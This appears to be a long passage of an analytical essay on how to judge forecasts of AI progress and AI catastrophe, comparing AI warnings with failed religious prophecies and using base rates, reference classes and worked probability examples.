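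The ranges they published that month will make Kokotajlo's forecast much easier to judge than Lifland's. Kokotajlo gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's dates for the same probabilities were June 2027 and October 2070. Brendan Halstead, the third author, was in between, with a median of January 2029. If there is no automated coder by the summer of 2030, that will be an outcome Kokotajlo gave less than a 10% chance, but it will count only slightly against Lifland's forecast.

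### The jump in November 2026

The largest revision came from a single report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. A small team had spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the result.

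Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They mean an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that such an AI would arrive by the end of 2028. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

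The forecasters inferred from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of such a large effect by November had been less than 4%. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Requiring the simulations to also match an estimate of 1.2 for May made the date later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion.

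A forecaster who keeps only the futures that match a measurement is assuming that the measurement is correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives an 80% chance to a slow model of AI progress and 20% to a fast one. A large speed-up has a 4% chance under the slow model and a 40% chance under the fast one. If the forecaster knows for certain that the speed-up is large, the fast model's probability rises from 20% to 71%. If METR would always report a large speed-up when there was one, but would also report one 20% of the time when there wasn't, the probability rises to only 36%. The reported speed-up should move the forecast in both cases, but how far depends heavily on how reliable METR's estimate is.

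Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, came to doubt how people were using METR's findings, which he had at first largely endorsed. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models as the main explanation for the acceleration. It did not rule out growth in the computing power used for experiments, which a company would naturally buy more of as its researchers became more productive. He also doubts that AI makes Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast, a figure he had used to explain the acceleration. By his calculation, a company with such an advantage would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40%, which he thinks implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

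Tadepalli calls people's reactions "suspiciously asymmetric" because they revised their forecasts heavily after METR's report. He thinks Google DeepMind's return to the front of the field is evidence in the other direction, since DeepMind caught up without an obvious lead in automating research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many of the revisions were overdue, because people had not listened when Anthropic and OpenAI described their progress months earlier. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

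Both complaints apply the rule about expected revisions. The AI Futures Project has now moved its dates earlier three times in a row, which could mean it was reacting too slowly. But if each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go in the same direction a quarter of the time.

Since August the team has forecast what will happen if AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. That condition makes sense for people who are also asking governments to slow AI down, but it may cause a more serious problem later, because the team could excuse almost any miss by deciding afterwards that a slowdown occurred. They could prevent this by saying now which laws, pauses or funding shortages would count as a slowdown. If none of these happens, the end of 2027 will be a fair test of the November forecast.

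### Faster AI is not the same as more dangerous AI

All these revisions concern when AI will gain particular abilities. They give no running estimate of the chance that AI will destroy humanity, so readers cannot tell from them whether the authors' confidence in catastrophe changes with the evidence. METR's report bears on the danger mainly by suggesting that there is less time to prepare. Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, but that separate claim needs evidence about how models behave.

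Even the step from faster research to superintelligence is uncertain. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research and moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. Tadepalli thinks they provide no evidence about whether an AI that excels at AI research would come to excel at everything else. People who expect slow progress often think that excelling in other fields would require data from outside AI research, which takes time to collect.

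That November, Paul Christiano, who once disagreed with Yudkowsky about how likely doom was, called for a pause and said AI could take over within six to twelve months, according to Mowshowitz. The word "could" makes this forecast hard to score. If he attached a probability to it, what happens by the end of 2027 would help test his view of the danger as well as his view of the pace.

### Yudkowsky's early forecasts

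Ben Garfinkel wrote *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* in 2022, partly because Yudkowsky was by then saying he was nearly certain that misaligned AI would kill everyone. The paper describes Yudkowsky's forecasting record as "at best fairly mixed" and says he tends to express dramatic views with too much confidence. The clearest examples are his failed forecasts of deadly nanotechnology and of superhuman AI built by his own team.

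Yudkowsky changed his mind about the outcome instead of rescuing these forecasts by moving their dates. Around 2000 he expected superintelligence to save humanity, but within a few years he had concluded that it would be lethal unless someone first learned how to give it the right goals. He therefore gave up the plan to build it as fast as possible, which had been his life's work. People who are protecting a prophecy rarely give up so much to reverse it. But he seems to have reached the new conclusion by thinking about how an AI's goals would work, with little help from experiments, and Garfinkel's complaint about overconfidence applies to it too.

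Garfinkel also criticized Yudkowsky's side of a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky thought a small project could make a sudden leap to superhuman AI without enormous computing power, while Hanson expected gradual progress across many organizations. AI has since improved in steps at several rich companies that use huge amounts of computing power, which seems to fit Hanson's view better. In 2017, however, after DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero taught itself to play Go at a superhuman level within days, Yudkowsky argued that events were departing from Hanson's view even more than he had predicted. They had not agreed beforehand which observations would settle the debate, so each could claim that events supported him.

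Readers of Garfinkel's post disagreed about how to treat an overconfident thinker. Some wanted to give Yudkowsky's views less weight than those of better-calibrated researchers. Others wanted to moderate his probabilities but keep the rest of his views, since he could be both unusually original and overconfident. The choice matters a lot because halving a 99% chance of extinction still leaves about 50%. A few bad forecasts, two of them from his early twenties, are not enough to determine how large the correction should be. Garfinkel later wrote that he would either drop the post's overall claim about how far to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly.

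### Sceptics who had to revise

Forecasts of slow AI progress can also be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared about 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they promised something within six months, someone who expected it to take six to 18 months would have done well.

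The largest errors were about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. Most forecasters expected a lower score, but AI had reached 94% by September.

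Todd's account of his own errors is a good model for revising a forecast. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread benchmark scores, where a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate. The number of misses he found overstates how badly forecasters did, because many of them made the same mistake about the same acceleration. Most of them were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or the size of the economy.

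Faster AI progress should still affect forecasts of catastrophe. Suppose a superforecaster gave superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving this century and a 2% chance of killing everyone if it did, for an overall risk of 0.4%. If recent progress raises the chance of arrival to 60% and the second figure stays the same, the overall risk triples to 1.2%. A sceptic who raises the chance of arrival but leaves the overall risk unchanged is implying that superintelligence would be safer than they used to think, and should explain why.

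Narayanan and Kapoor, the best-known academic sceptics of rapid transformation by AI, have changed their emphasis more than their central claim. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected treating it like a separate species. It already accepted that a "normal" technology could transform society. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people that summer, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) said that anyone who had come to share their view because of GPT-5 might have misunderstood the thesis. Turning down this support is a good sign, because a sceptic could easily count a weak model as confirmation and later dismiss a strong one as irrelevant.

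By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expected capabilities to keep improving quickly and took seriously the possibility that AI would automate AI research (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*). They still thought human institutions would set the pace of social change. They also saw a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI had improved rapidly, and open-ended work, where it had improved much less.

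People can test whether this gap persists, though critics could call it a way for Kapoor and colleagues to rescue their view, since AI has beaten so many of the tests that sceptics once set. Kapoor and colleagues asked AI agents to carry out open-ended research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The team plans to repeat the exercise regularly with better models. If reviewers begin to accept the papers, the claim about open-ended work will be harder to defend, though slow institutions could still delay the effects on society. Kapoor and colleagues have named the observation that should change their minds, but they have not said how likely they think it is by a given date, so people cannot yet score their forecast as they can Kokotajlo's.

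## Whether AI warnings belong in the same class as failed prophecies

People can argue against warnings of AI catastrophe without knowing anything about AI. They can reason that announcements that the world is about to end have always failed, that AI warnings are such announcements, and that AI warnings will therefore probably fail. Reasoning like this is often sensible. Someone who gets an email from a prince offering to share a fortune can delete it without investigating the prince, because earlier emails like it were frauds. The comparison works because it also contains a request for money in advance, which is what made the others frauds. AI warnings clearly share some features with failed prophecies, but it is much less clear that they share whatever made the prophecies fail.

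### Briggs's comparison with a coming god

In 2022 the social scientist Ryan Briggs imagined a man who says God is coming to Earth, perhaps in 20 years and perhaps in 200. If people are ready, they will have heaven on earth, and their descendants may spread across the galaxy. If they aren't, they will die or suffer something worse. Briggs thought most arguments for spending heavily on AI safety research have the same form, with a superintelligent machine in place of God. He gave arguments of this form almost no weight, because people have heard many of them and all have been wrong so far. Surveys of worried experts did little to change his mind, since trusting the believers' own authorities would also have misled people in the past.

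Briggs's class covers any claim that a godlike being may arrive soon, bringing paradise if people prepare and ruin if they don't. It is narrower than the class of all predictions of great change but wider than the class of predictions about one technology. A reader replied that a wider class would include warnings that were right, and gave three examples. A physicist in 1942 says that atomic weapons are coming. A doctor in January 2020 wants to lock down a province to stop a new disease. A scout in 1519 tells the Aztec ruler that strangers have landed in giant boats. An Aztec who ignored the scout because the priests' predictions had always failed would have made a fatal mistake. Briggs could fairly leave these warnings out because none of them includes a promise of paradise, but that promise isn't obviously what made the earlier prophecies fail.

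People have also learned less from the failed prophecies than their number suggests. Most of the 200 or more end dates on Wikipedia's list come from Judaism, Christianity and Islam, and many forecasters calculated theirs from the same few books of scripture. The failed dates are excellent evidence against predicting the future from the Book of Daniel, but much weaker evidence against a forecast reached by another method.

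Another reader conceded that AI safety researchers, like religious believers, take strange ideas seriously, but thought they reason better than most sects because they invite criticism and argue for years. William Miller's followers could have made the same claim about their own movement.

### Scholars of religion on AI

The best-known academic work on the resemblance is *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2008), by Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion. He identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people into purified bodies fit to live there. He found all three in popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both men complain that human bodies learn slowly and die early. They expect people to copy their minds into machines and live forever in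 a virtual world, where sufficiently powerful computers could bring back the dead.

These parallels are close, and Kurzweil himself has called his work a spiritual quest. But Geraci was writing about Moravec and Kurzweil, who promise salvation, not about people who think AI will kill everyone. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he does not try to refute anyone, but argues that religious ideas in popular science deserve public debate because they influence funding and policy, whether or not the predictions are accurate.

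In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) compares warnings about AI to the typical apocalyptic story, which Thelot divides into six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a moment when humanity's survival is at stake, a rescue by some higher power, and a utopia. In the AI version, mass unemployment is the time of trials, and the researcher who makes superintelligence safe is the rescuer. Thelot concludes that the AI apocalypse is no different from earlier ones, and that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties.

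Filling all six stages requires combining the beliefs of two groups. Enthusiasts supply the prophecy, that technology will free people from their bodies, and most of the utopia. The mortal danger comes mainly from pessimists. For someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, the story stops at the fourth stage. The scheme is also too broad. Thelot's own examples of the danger and the rescue include an approaching asteroid and scientists who work out how to divert it at the last second. If astronomers find an asteroid on course for Earth, its fit with the pattern will be no reason to ignore them.

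### Apocalypse and extinction as false friends

Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas about extinction, thinks that people who make comparisons like Thelot's confuse apocalypse with extinction. He calls the two "false friends", the linguist's term for words that look alike in two languages but mean different things, such as the English "gift" and the German *Gift*, which means poison. In his view, an apocalypse gives history a meaning because it reveals the purpose of events and justice is finally done, whereas extinction ends meaning because the universe continues with nobody left to care about justice.

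Ancient ideas that resemble extinction mostly fit his account. The Greek philosopher Xenophanes believed that floods had wiped out all human life infinitely many times, but also that the cosmic order would always bring people back, a belief that gives people little reason to prevent the next flood (Salon, 2023).

Moynihan's contrast is harder to apply to people who think superintelligence will bring either extinction or a permanent paradise, as many in AI safety do, because the promise of paradise still resembles religious hope. The contrast also concerns what a prediction means, not how often such predictions come true. Someone could predict a meaningless end of the world because of a dream, and that forecast would be as worthless as Harold Camping's.

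### When a familiar story is a clue

People often describe real dangers with stories they already know. In 1932 the mining engineer T. A. Rickard warned that metal weapons might destroy civilization, and compared his contemporaries to Belshazzar, the people of Nineveh and the Gadarene swine, all from the Bible. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a 2026 essay by Ben Landau-Taylor, quotes the passage as typical of its time. Civilization survived, but the belief behind Rickard's warning, that each war would bring more destructive weapons, was correct, and in 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

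A warning's resemblance to a religious story is poor evidence that the warning is false, though it can be evidence of where the belief came from. If two students both write on a test that seven times eight is 56, the match doesn't suggest copying, because the right answer explains it. If both write 53, one of them probably copied. Similarly, resemblance to religion suggests a cultural cause when the subject of the warning doesn't explain the shared feature.

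Warnings about superintelligence describe a being far more powerful than people because that is what the word means, so this likeness to God needs no other explanation. It is harder to explain from computer science alone why so many writers expect the dead to return. The timing of the predictions is also somewhat suspicious. Emergence Magazine's *beginning with the end* recounts the literary critic Frank Kermode's view that people want time to have a shape, with themselves at a privileged point in it. Forecasters who expect the decisive moment of history within their own lifetimes should consider whether they share this wish. Measurements of AI progress partly answer this suspicion, because someone without the wish would get the same results.

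Comparing cultures is a more direct test, because a belief that comes from Christianity should be rarer where Christianity has had less influence. Geraci's example is Japan, where, in Shinto, natural and manufactured objects can have spiritual power. When Japanese factories first installed robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. Popular writing on robots in Japan developed without Moravec's longing to escape the body, so that longing probably does owe something to Christianity. Nobody seems to have compared fear of extinction across cultures as carefully. Several Chinese scientists, including Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. That is some evidence against a purely Christian origin for the fear, but it is weak because Chinese and Western researchers read the same papers.

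Finding a cultural cause may be most useful for understanding which versions of the danger get attention. A reader of Briggs's argument suggested that the story of one godlike machine turning on its makers spreads easily because it is familiar. In a less dramatic version, many AI systems gradually take over economic decisions until people have little influence left. People may be underrating this version because it has no single villain or day of reckoning.

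### Five classes and their records

Any event belongs to many classes, and each can give a different base rate. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* quotes Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote *Superforecasting*, illustrating the problem with the possibility of Greece leaving the euro. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could still count failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency.

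Religious end dates have the worst record of any class of predictions that people compare with AI warnings. They also have the least in common with the better AI warnings, which rely on arguments about how machines learn. Volunteers compiled the list of these end dates from claims that people remembered mostly because the claims had failed.

Fears of new technology have a more mixed record. The Pessimists Archive, a popular online collection, reprints old newspaper alarms about bicycles, novels and other things. Its editors look for fears that seem silly today, so it can't show how many fears were justified. In a study published by the European Environment Agency in 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 environmental and health warnings that critics had called false alarms, and judged that only four were. In many of the others, the danger was real or still in dispute. Hansen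 and Tickner favor precaution, which may have influenced their judgments, but they started from their opponents' examples.

The critics' best comparison is with forecasts that industry will destroy civilization, because scientists and statesmen made them and explained how it would happen. Landau-Taylor finds that such fears became popular only after the First World War. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament in 1932 that the next war would wipe out European civilization, mainly from the air. Later generations feared radioactive fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, nuclear winter and global warming. In Landau-Taylor's account, each fear starts with a sound argument that some process would be fatal if it went far enough. Writers then use shakier assumptions to describe how this could happen within a decade or two, and popularizers drop the caveats.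 After 20 or 30 years most people lose interest, though nobody has settled the argument.

He thinks AI warnings are following the same course, and that the people who issue them go from "possible" to "soon" because they "just kind of feel a vibe". The graded predictions in *AI 2027* are some evidence against this, at least for AI's capabilities. His criticism is stronger against the inference from capable AI to extinction.

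Landau-Taylor chose his cases because they were popular, and he mentions others, such as engineered pandemics and self-replicating nanotechnology, that never caught on. He also judges every case by whether civilization survived, which hides large differences. The Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's population, so Baldwin was right to expect a catastrophe, though wrong that civilization would end. Pollution fell after rich countries made industry install filters and treat its waste, so some of the warnings about it may have helped prevent the harm. Landau-Taylor himself advises readers to judge each forecast on its technical merits. His history is a good reason to demand a complete argument for AI risk, but it doesn't show that the current argument has gaps.

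Warnings from a field's own experts form another class. In their 2017 book *Warnings*, Richard Clarke, a former White House official, and R. P. Eddy looked for experts who had foreseen past disasters such as Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima nuclear accident. They also considered people warning of future disasters, including Yudkowsky. Every expert in the first group was right, because Clarke and Eddy had looked only where disaster had struck. Experts also raise false alarms. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms, but the epidemics they feared never came, and governments later relaxed the rules on such experiments.

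AI researchers' record as forecasters depends on which years you count. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported that most of them were disappointed with the field's progress over the previous 25 years, and Japan's heavily funded Fifth Generation project ended in failure in 1992. A critic could once have grouped AI warnings with the field's broken promises. But in the forecasts Todd reviewed, most people had expected too little progress.

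The last class consists of encounters with a stronger power. The Aztec Empire fell in 1521, two years after the Spanish arrived. In New Zealand, the first Māori groups to acquire muskets devastated their neighbors in the early nineteenth century. But Japan stayed independent after American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s, and Ethiopia defeated an Italian army in 1896. People who compare AI to conquest usually recall a few striking cases without counting the rest. These cases are also events rather than warnings. The fate of the Aztecs is evidence about what could happen once a superintelligence exists, not about whether anyone will build one.

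### An attempt to use several classes at once

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) tried to avoid choosing a single class. He listed several kinds of events that an AI catastrophe might resemble and used each to estimate the chance of human extinction within 50 years of superhuman AI.

| Class | What he measured | Weighted average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | Share of other species that died out | 6.7% | 0% to 67% |
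| Threatening inventions | Chance of human extinction, given none so far | 3.9% | 0.6% to 6.3% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% | Almost 0% to 58.5% |
| AI systems to date | Chance of an accident that kills everyone | 0.07% | 0% to 0.1% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% | 0% to 0.06% |

The averages for new species and known threats differ by a factor of more than 1,000. Choices within a class matter almost as much. About half of very large animal species died out soon after humans arrived, but humans may be unusual, since other great apes have not driven species to extinction. Dividing that share by the eight living species of great ape gives about 6%, and dividing it by 450 species of primate gives 0.1%. For inventions, Freitas-Groff gets a 0.6% chance of extinction if he counts them one by one and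 6.3% if he groups them into categories, because grouping leaves a shorter record without disaster, which is weaker evidence of safety.

His estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070 ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on how he combined the classes. He calls the work rough and admits that he used his own judgment to decide which inventions counted as threatening. He also acknowledges the problem of "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it, but replies that the exercise at least shows which comparisons a person has to rely on to reach a high or low number. Most of his classes don't support a better-than-even chance of doom, so anyone as confident as Yudkowsky needs a strong argument specific to AI, while anyone who dismisses the risk entirely has to explain why the fate of other species is irrelevant.

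Forecasters call an estimate based on similar cases an "outside view". *Taboo "Outside View"*, an essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, complains that people now use the term for many other things, including loose analogies. Saying "this sounds like a religion" without counting cases is only an analogy. Freitas-Groff's figures, though rough, are an outside view in the original sense.

### Coffee and the missing count

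Scott Alexander criticized arguing from examples in 2024, after a social media thread made light of fears about AI by pointing out that people had once worried about coffee, which turned out to be fine. He answered that people had also worried too little about tobacco, leaded gasoline and the painkiller OxyContin. He argued that one false alarm shows only that false alarms happen, which everyone already knew. An example chosen at random would be slightly informative, but a person looking for false alarms will always find one. Coffee also wasn't a clear false alarm, since kings had feared that coffeehouses would breed revolution, and some coffeehouses did.

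He then noticed the same fault in an argument he had liked. The AI researcher Stuart Russell points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that experts can be wrong when they call something impossible, but not how often, since they have also been right to call perpetual motion machines impossible.

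A list of false alarms is uninformative without a count of the real dangers that people warned about and those they missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 out of 1,000 new technologies turn out to be seriously harmful, and that people raise false alarms about 160 of the rest. If they also warn about 40 of the harmful ones, 40 of their 200 warnings are right. That is 20%, four times the base rate of 5%, so a warning is useful evidence of danger. If they warn about only eight of the harmful ones, eight of their 168 warnings are right. That is about 5%, so a warning provides almost no information. The list of 160 false alarms is the same in both cases, but people missed ten dangers in the first and 42 in the second.

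Some of the dangers that Alexander calls neglected had drawn accurate warnings, which people ignored. Public health experts objected to leaded gasoline in the 1920s, soon after it went on sale. Anyone calculating how often warnings come true should count that one as correct.

Unlike the coffee thread, a 2025 online essay collected old warnings that had come true, at least by the standards of the people who gave them. Critics of past innovations had feared, for example, that people would stop reciting poetry from memory and singing together for entertainment, and few people now do either. One reader replied with warnings that had failed, including a prediction of the Rapture from the month before and the claim that the game Dungeons & Dragons would lead to satanism. This reader thought that both lists were cherry-picked and that sceptics are claiming that people generally tend to overestimate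 new threats. Testing that claim requires unbiased data. Another reader objected that warnings of moral decline differ in kind from warnings that everyone will die, so neither list was much help in judging warnings about AI.

The readers disagreed about how to score the Year 2000 bug. Many older programs stored years as two digits and might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Programmers spent years fixing them, and little went wrong. Some readers counted the warnings as a false alarm because countries that had done much less to fix their programs also had few problems. Others replied that those countries may have had fewer computers, or used software that American companies had already fixed.

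### What an unbiased sample would require

A researcher who wanted a fair record would have to define the class of warnings before looking at any outcomes. The warnings should come from sources written at the time, such as every issue of certain scientific journals over 50 years, because later collections tend to include the memorable ones. The researcher would also need written rules for how to count partial harm and disasters that people may have prevented, and at least two people should apply the rules separately to see whether they agree. Warnings that repeat one another should count as one. A second search, starting from actual disasters, would show how many came without a warning.

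Nobody appears to have published such a sample. Rode and Fischbeck's collection has a clear subject but covers only climate forecasts. Hansen and Tickner examined alleged false alarms without a matching search for correct warnings. Freitas-Groff counted mostly events, not warnings. Alexander suspects that a proper count may be impossible, and it would involve many disputed judgments like the one over the Year 2000 bug. A smaller, more practical project could cover only warnings by scientists about their own fields that described a mechanism and predicted at least a million deaths, excluding anything based on scripture. Many AI warnings would belong to that class, but nobody yet knows how often warnings in it have proved correct.

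## What failed prophecies show about the size of a risk

Failed prophecies of the end of the world are evidence about how reliable the prophets are, but only sometimes about how dangerous the world is. They can mislead people in the same way as the false alarms in Aesop's fable, in which a shepherd boy keeps shouting that a wolf is attacking the sheep when there is no wolf. The villagers have good reason to stop believing him, but his lies do not make wolves any rarer, and nobody helps when one comes.

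### What 200 failures imply

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to estimate the chance of an event that has happened rarely or never. If it has happened *s* times in *n* attempts, his rule of succession gives the chance of it happening on the next attempt as

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

After 200 failed prophecies and no successful ones, the next claim of the same kind has a chance of 1/202, or about 0.5%.

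That figure depends on Laplace's questionable assumption that, before the first attempt, every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Under that assumption, the first prophet in history had an even chance of being right, and the second had a one-in-three chance. Someone who would have given the first prophet one chance in 10,000 learns much less from the record, and might lower the estimate only to one in 10,200.

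The rule also treats the prophecies as 200 separate tests of the same unknown success rate, although many of the prophets used the same few books of scripture. If they used only 20 distinct methods, the record amounts to 20 failures, and the rule gives 1/22, or 4.5%. The rule also can't show whether an AI warning is the same kind of claim as these prophecies, which is the reference class problem again.

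Laplace's rule is for people who know nothing about a question except the count of past outcomes. His own example was the sunrise. He took recorded history to be 5,000 years long and calculated odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the Sun would rise the next day. He added that the odds are far better for anyone who understands why it rises.

The 0.5% is also the chance that a given prophecy is right, which doesn't measure the danger to the world. The world doesn't become more dangerous when more people make predictions about it, yet if ten more prophets announced dates tomorrow, the rule would give almost a 5% chance that at least one of them is right.

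*Memetic Judo #1*, an online essay on answering common objections to AI safety, calls the argument from failed prophets valid but weak. One of its examples is the number of horses and mules in the United States, which departed sharply from its earlier trend. A reader replied that past experience also counts against AI doom, because new machines usually break down when first run at full power, and a runaway AI would have to outwit humanity without a fatal fault in its software. The reader accepted that this could happen, but asked how anyone could be 90% sure of it. This is a fair use of past experience because AI is a machine, so the record of other machines is relevant to it.

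### A warning from someone who is usually wrong

Suppose the available evidence gives a new technology a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and a forecaster then warns about it. She warns about 90% of dangerous technologies and 10% of harmless ones (her false-alarm rate). Out of 10,000 such technologies, 200 are dangerous and 9,800 are harmless. She warns about 180 of the dangerous ones and 980 of the harmless ones, so 180 of her 1,160 warnings are right. Her warning should raise the estimate from 2% to 15.5%.

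If her false-alarm rate is 90%, she warns about 8,820 harmless technologies, and only 180 of her 9,000 warnings (2%) are right. A technology therefore has the same 2% chance of being dangerous after her warning as before it. The table adds a third forecaster, who warns more often when there is no danger than when there is.

| Forecaster | Warns about real dangers | Warns about harmless cases | Risk after a warning | Risk after silence |
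|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 10% | 15.5% | 0.2% |
| Indiscriminate | 90% | 90% | 2% | 2% |
| Perverse | 30% | 60% | 1% | 3.4% |

A forecaster's terrible record makes their warning worthless as evidence, but it isn't a reason to estimate the risk as lower than the other evidence supports. The absence of a warning from someone who warns indiscriminately is also worthless as evidence, though it is quite reassuring when the forecaster is careful.

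A warning should make people feel safer only if it comes from a perverse forecaster, one who is more likely to warn when the danger is smaller. A lobbyist might do this by raising alarms about a rival's harmless product while saying nothing about his own dangerous one. Doomsday prophets seem to be indiscriminate rather than perverse, since they have made their announcements in good times and bad.

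A failed warning can also be a reason to lower the estimate of a risk if it tested the mechanism behind that risk. Paul Ehrlich expected population to outgrow the food supply, but farmers produced more food per person decade after decade. That was evidence about the food supply itself, and it would have been equally good evidence if nobody had predicted a famine. Harold Camping's failed prediction of Judgment Day tested only his reading of the Bible.

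A forecaster's record stops mattering once people can examine the danger for themselves. If a doomsday preacher known for failed prophecies had been the first to report the asteroid 2024 YR4, astronomers would have observed it and calculated the same 3.1% chance of it hitting Earth.

A forecaster's record matters less for the results of AI experiments that any competent laboratory can repeat than for claims that depend on judgment, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that extinction is nearly certain.

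### Why a good alarm is often wrong

Most smoke detectors go off far more often for burnt toast than for fires, but people keep them. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse named the smoke-detector principle after this and used it to explain why evolution left people with so much needless anxiety. Our ancestors wasted only a little energy if they ran from a rustle in the grass that turned out to be the wind, but they could die if they stayed put and it was a lion.

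An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth having. If acting on an alarm costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L*, it is worth acting whenever the probability of danger is greater than *C*/*L*. Suppose evacuating an office costs $2,000 in lost work and a fire with people inside would cost $2 million. Evacuating is then worthwhile if the probability of a fire is greater than 0.1%. Even if only one alarm in 100 is real, 100 evacuations cost $200,000 and prevent a loss of $2 million.

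Critics who only count false doomsday warnings have therefore not shown that people should ignore the next one. But the principle is a reason to take precautions, not evidence that the predicted disaster is coming.

The principle also works only if false alarms are cheap. If the world had spent 1% of a year's output on each of 200 prophecies, it would have spent two years' output in total. A threat of eternal damnation makes *L* infinite and the threshold zero, so people would have to obey every prophet who made one, however poor the evidence. The principle is therefore useful only when there is some independent reason to think a threat is real.

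False alarms also do harm if people stop responding to them. Suppose a sensitive detector catches 95% of fires, but its false alarms annoy people so much that they leave the building only half the time it sounds. It then gets them out in 47.5% of fires. A less sensitive detector that catches 80% of fires, and that people obey 90% of the time, gets them out in 72%. Advocates who warn of extinction with every new AI model similarly risk being ignored so often that they protect people less than they would by warning less often.

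### Pinker's case for discounting doom

Steven Pinker thinks false alarms about catastrophe are very harmful. In a newspaper essay adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he blames the nuclear arms race of the 1960s on fear of a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 because of weapons that Saddam Hussein might have been developing. President George W. Bush said the country could not wait for final proof, which might come as a mushroom cloud.

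Bush applied the smoke-detector principle to a very expensive precaution. Pinker's examples would count heavily against a ban on AI that governments enforced by bombing data centers, but much less against outside testing of AI systems.

Pinker also argues that people have only so much money, brainpower and anxiety to devote to threats. Climate change and nuclear war are unmistakable threats, and he fears that adding exotic ones will dilute the sense of urgency. He writes that people are bad at judging small probabilities, so they may worry as much about a science-fiction plot as about a real hazard if both are equally easy to imagine.

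*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* considers a similar complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as misinformation and biased decisions. One version of the complaint is that this talk inflates hype and investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to 2023, but the paper finds no evidence that warnings caused this. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the warnings. Extra money could also pay for work on both kinds of harm. This doesn't refute Pinker, since attention surely has some limit, but the claim that one worry is crowding out another needs evidence.

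His greatest fear is fatalism. In a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, most of the people who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that they had to focus on looking after themselves and those they loved. This could mean that expecting doom makes people selfish, or that people who have already withdrawn from public life find doom easier to believe. People who hear that the chance is 5%, and that governments could reduce it, may also react quite differently from those who think the end is probable.

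Pinker concedes that people's emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real. Warnings can lead to war, distraction and despair, which is a reason to be careful about issuing them, but these harms don't make a disaster any less likely. He needs other arguments to show that the risks are small.

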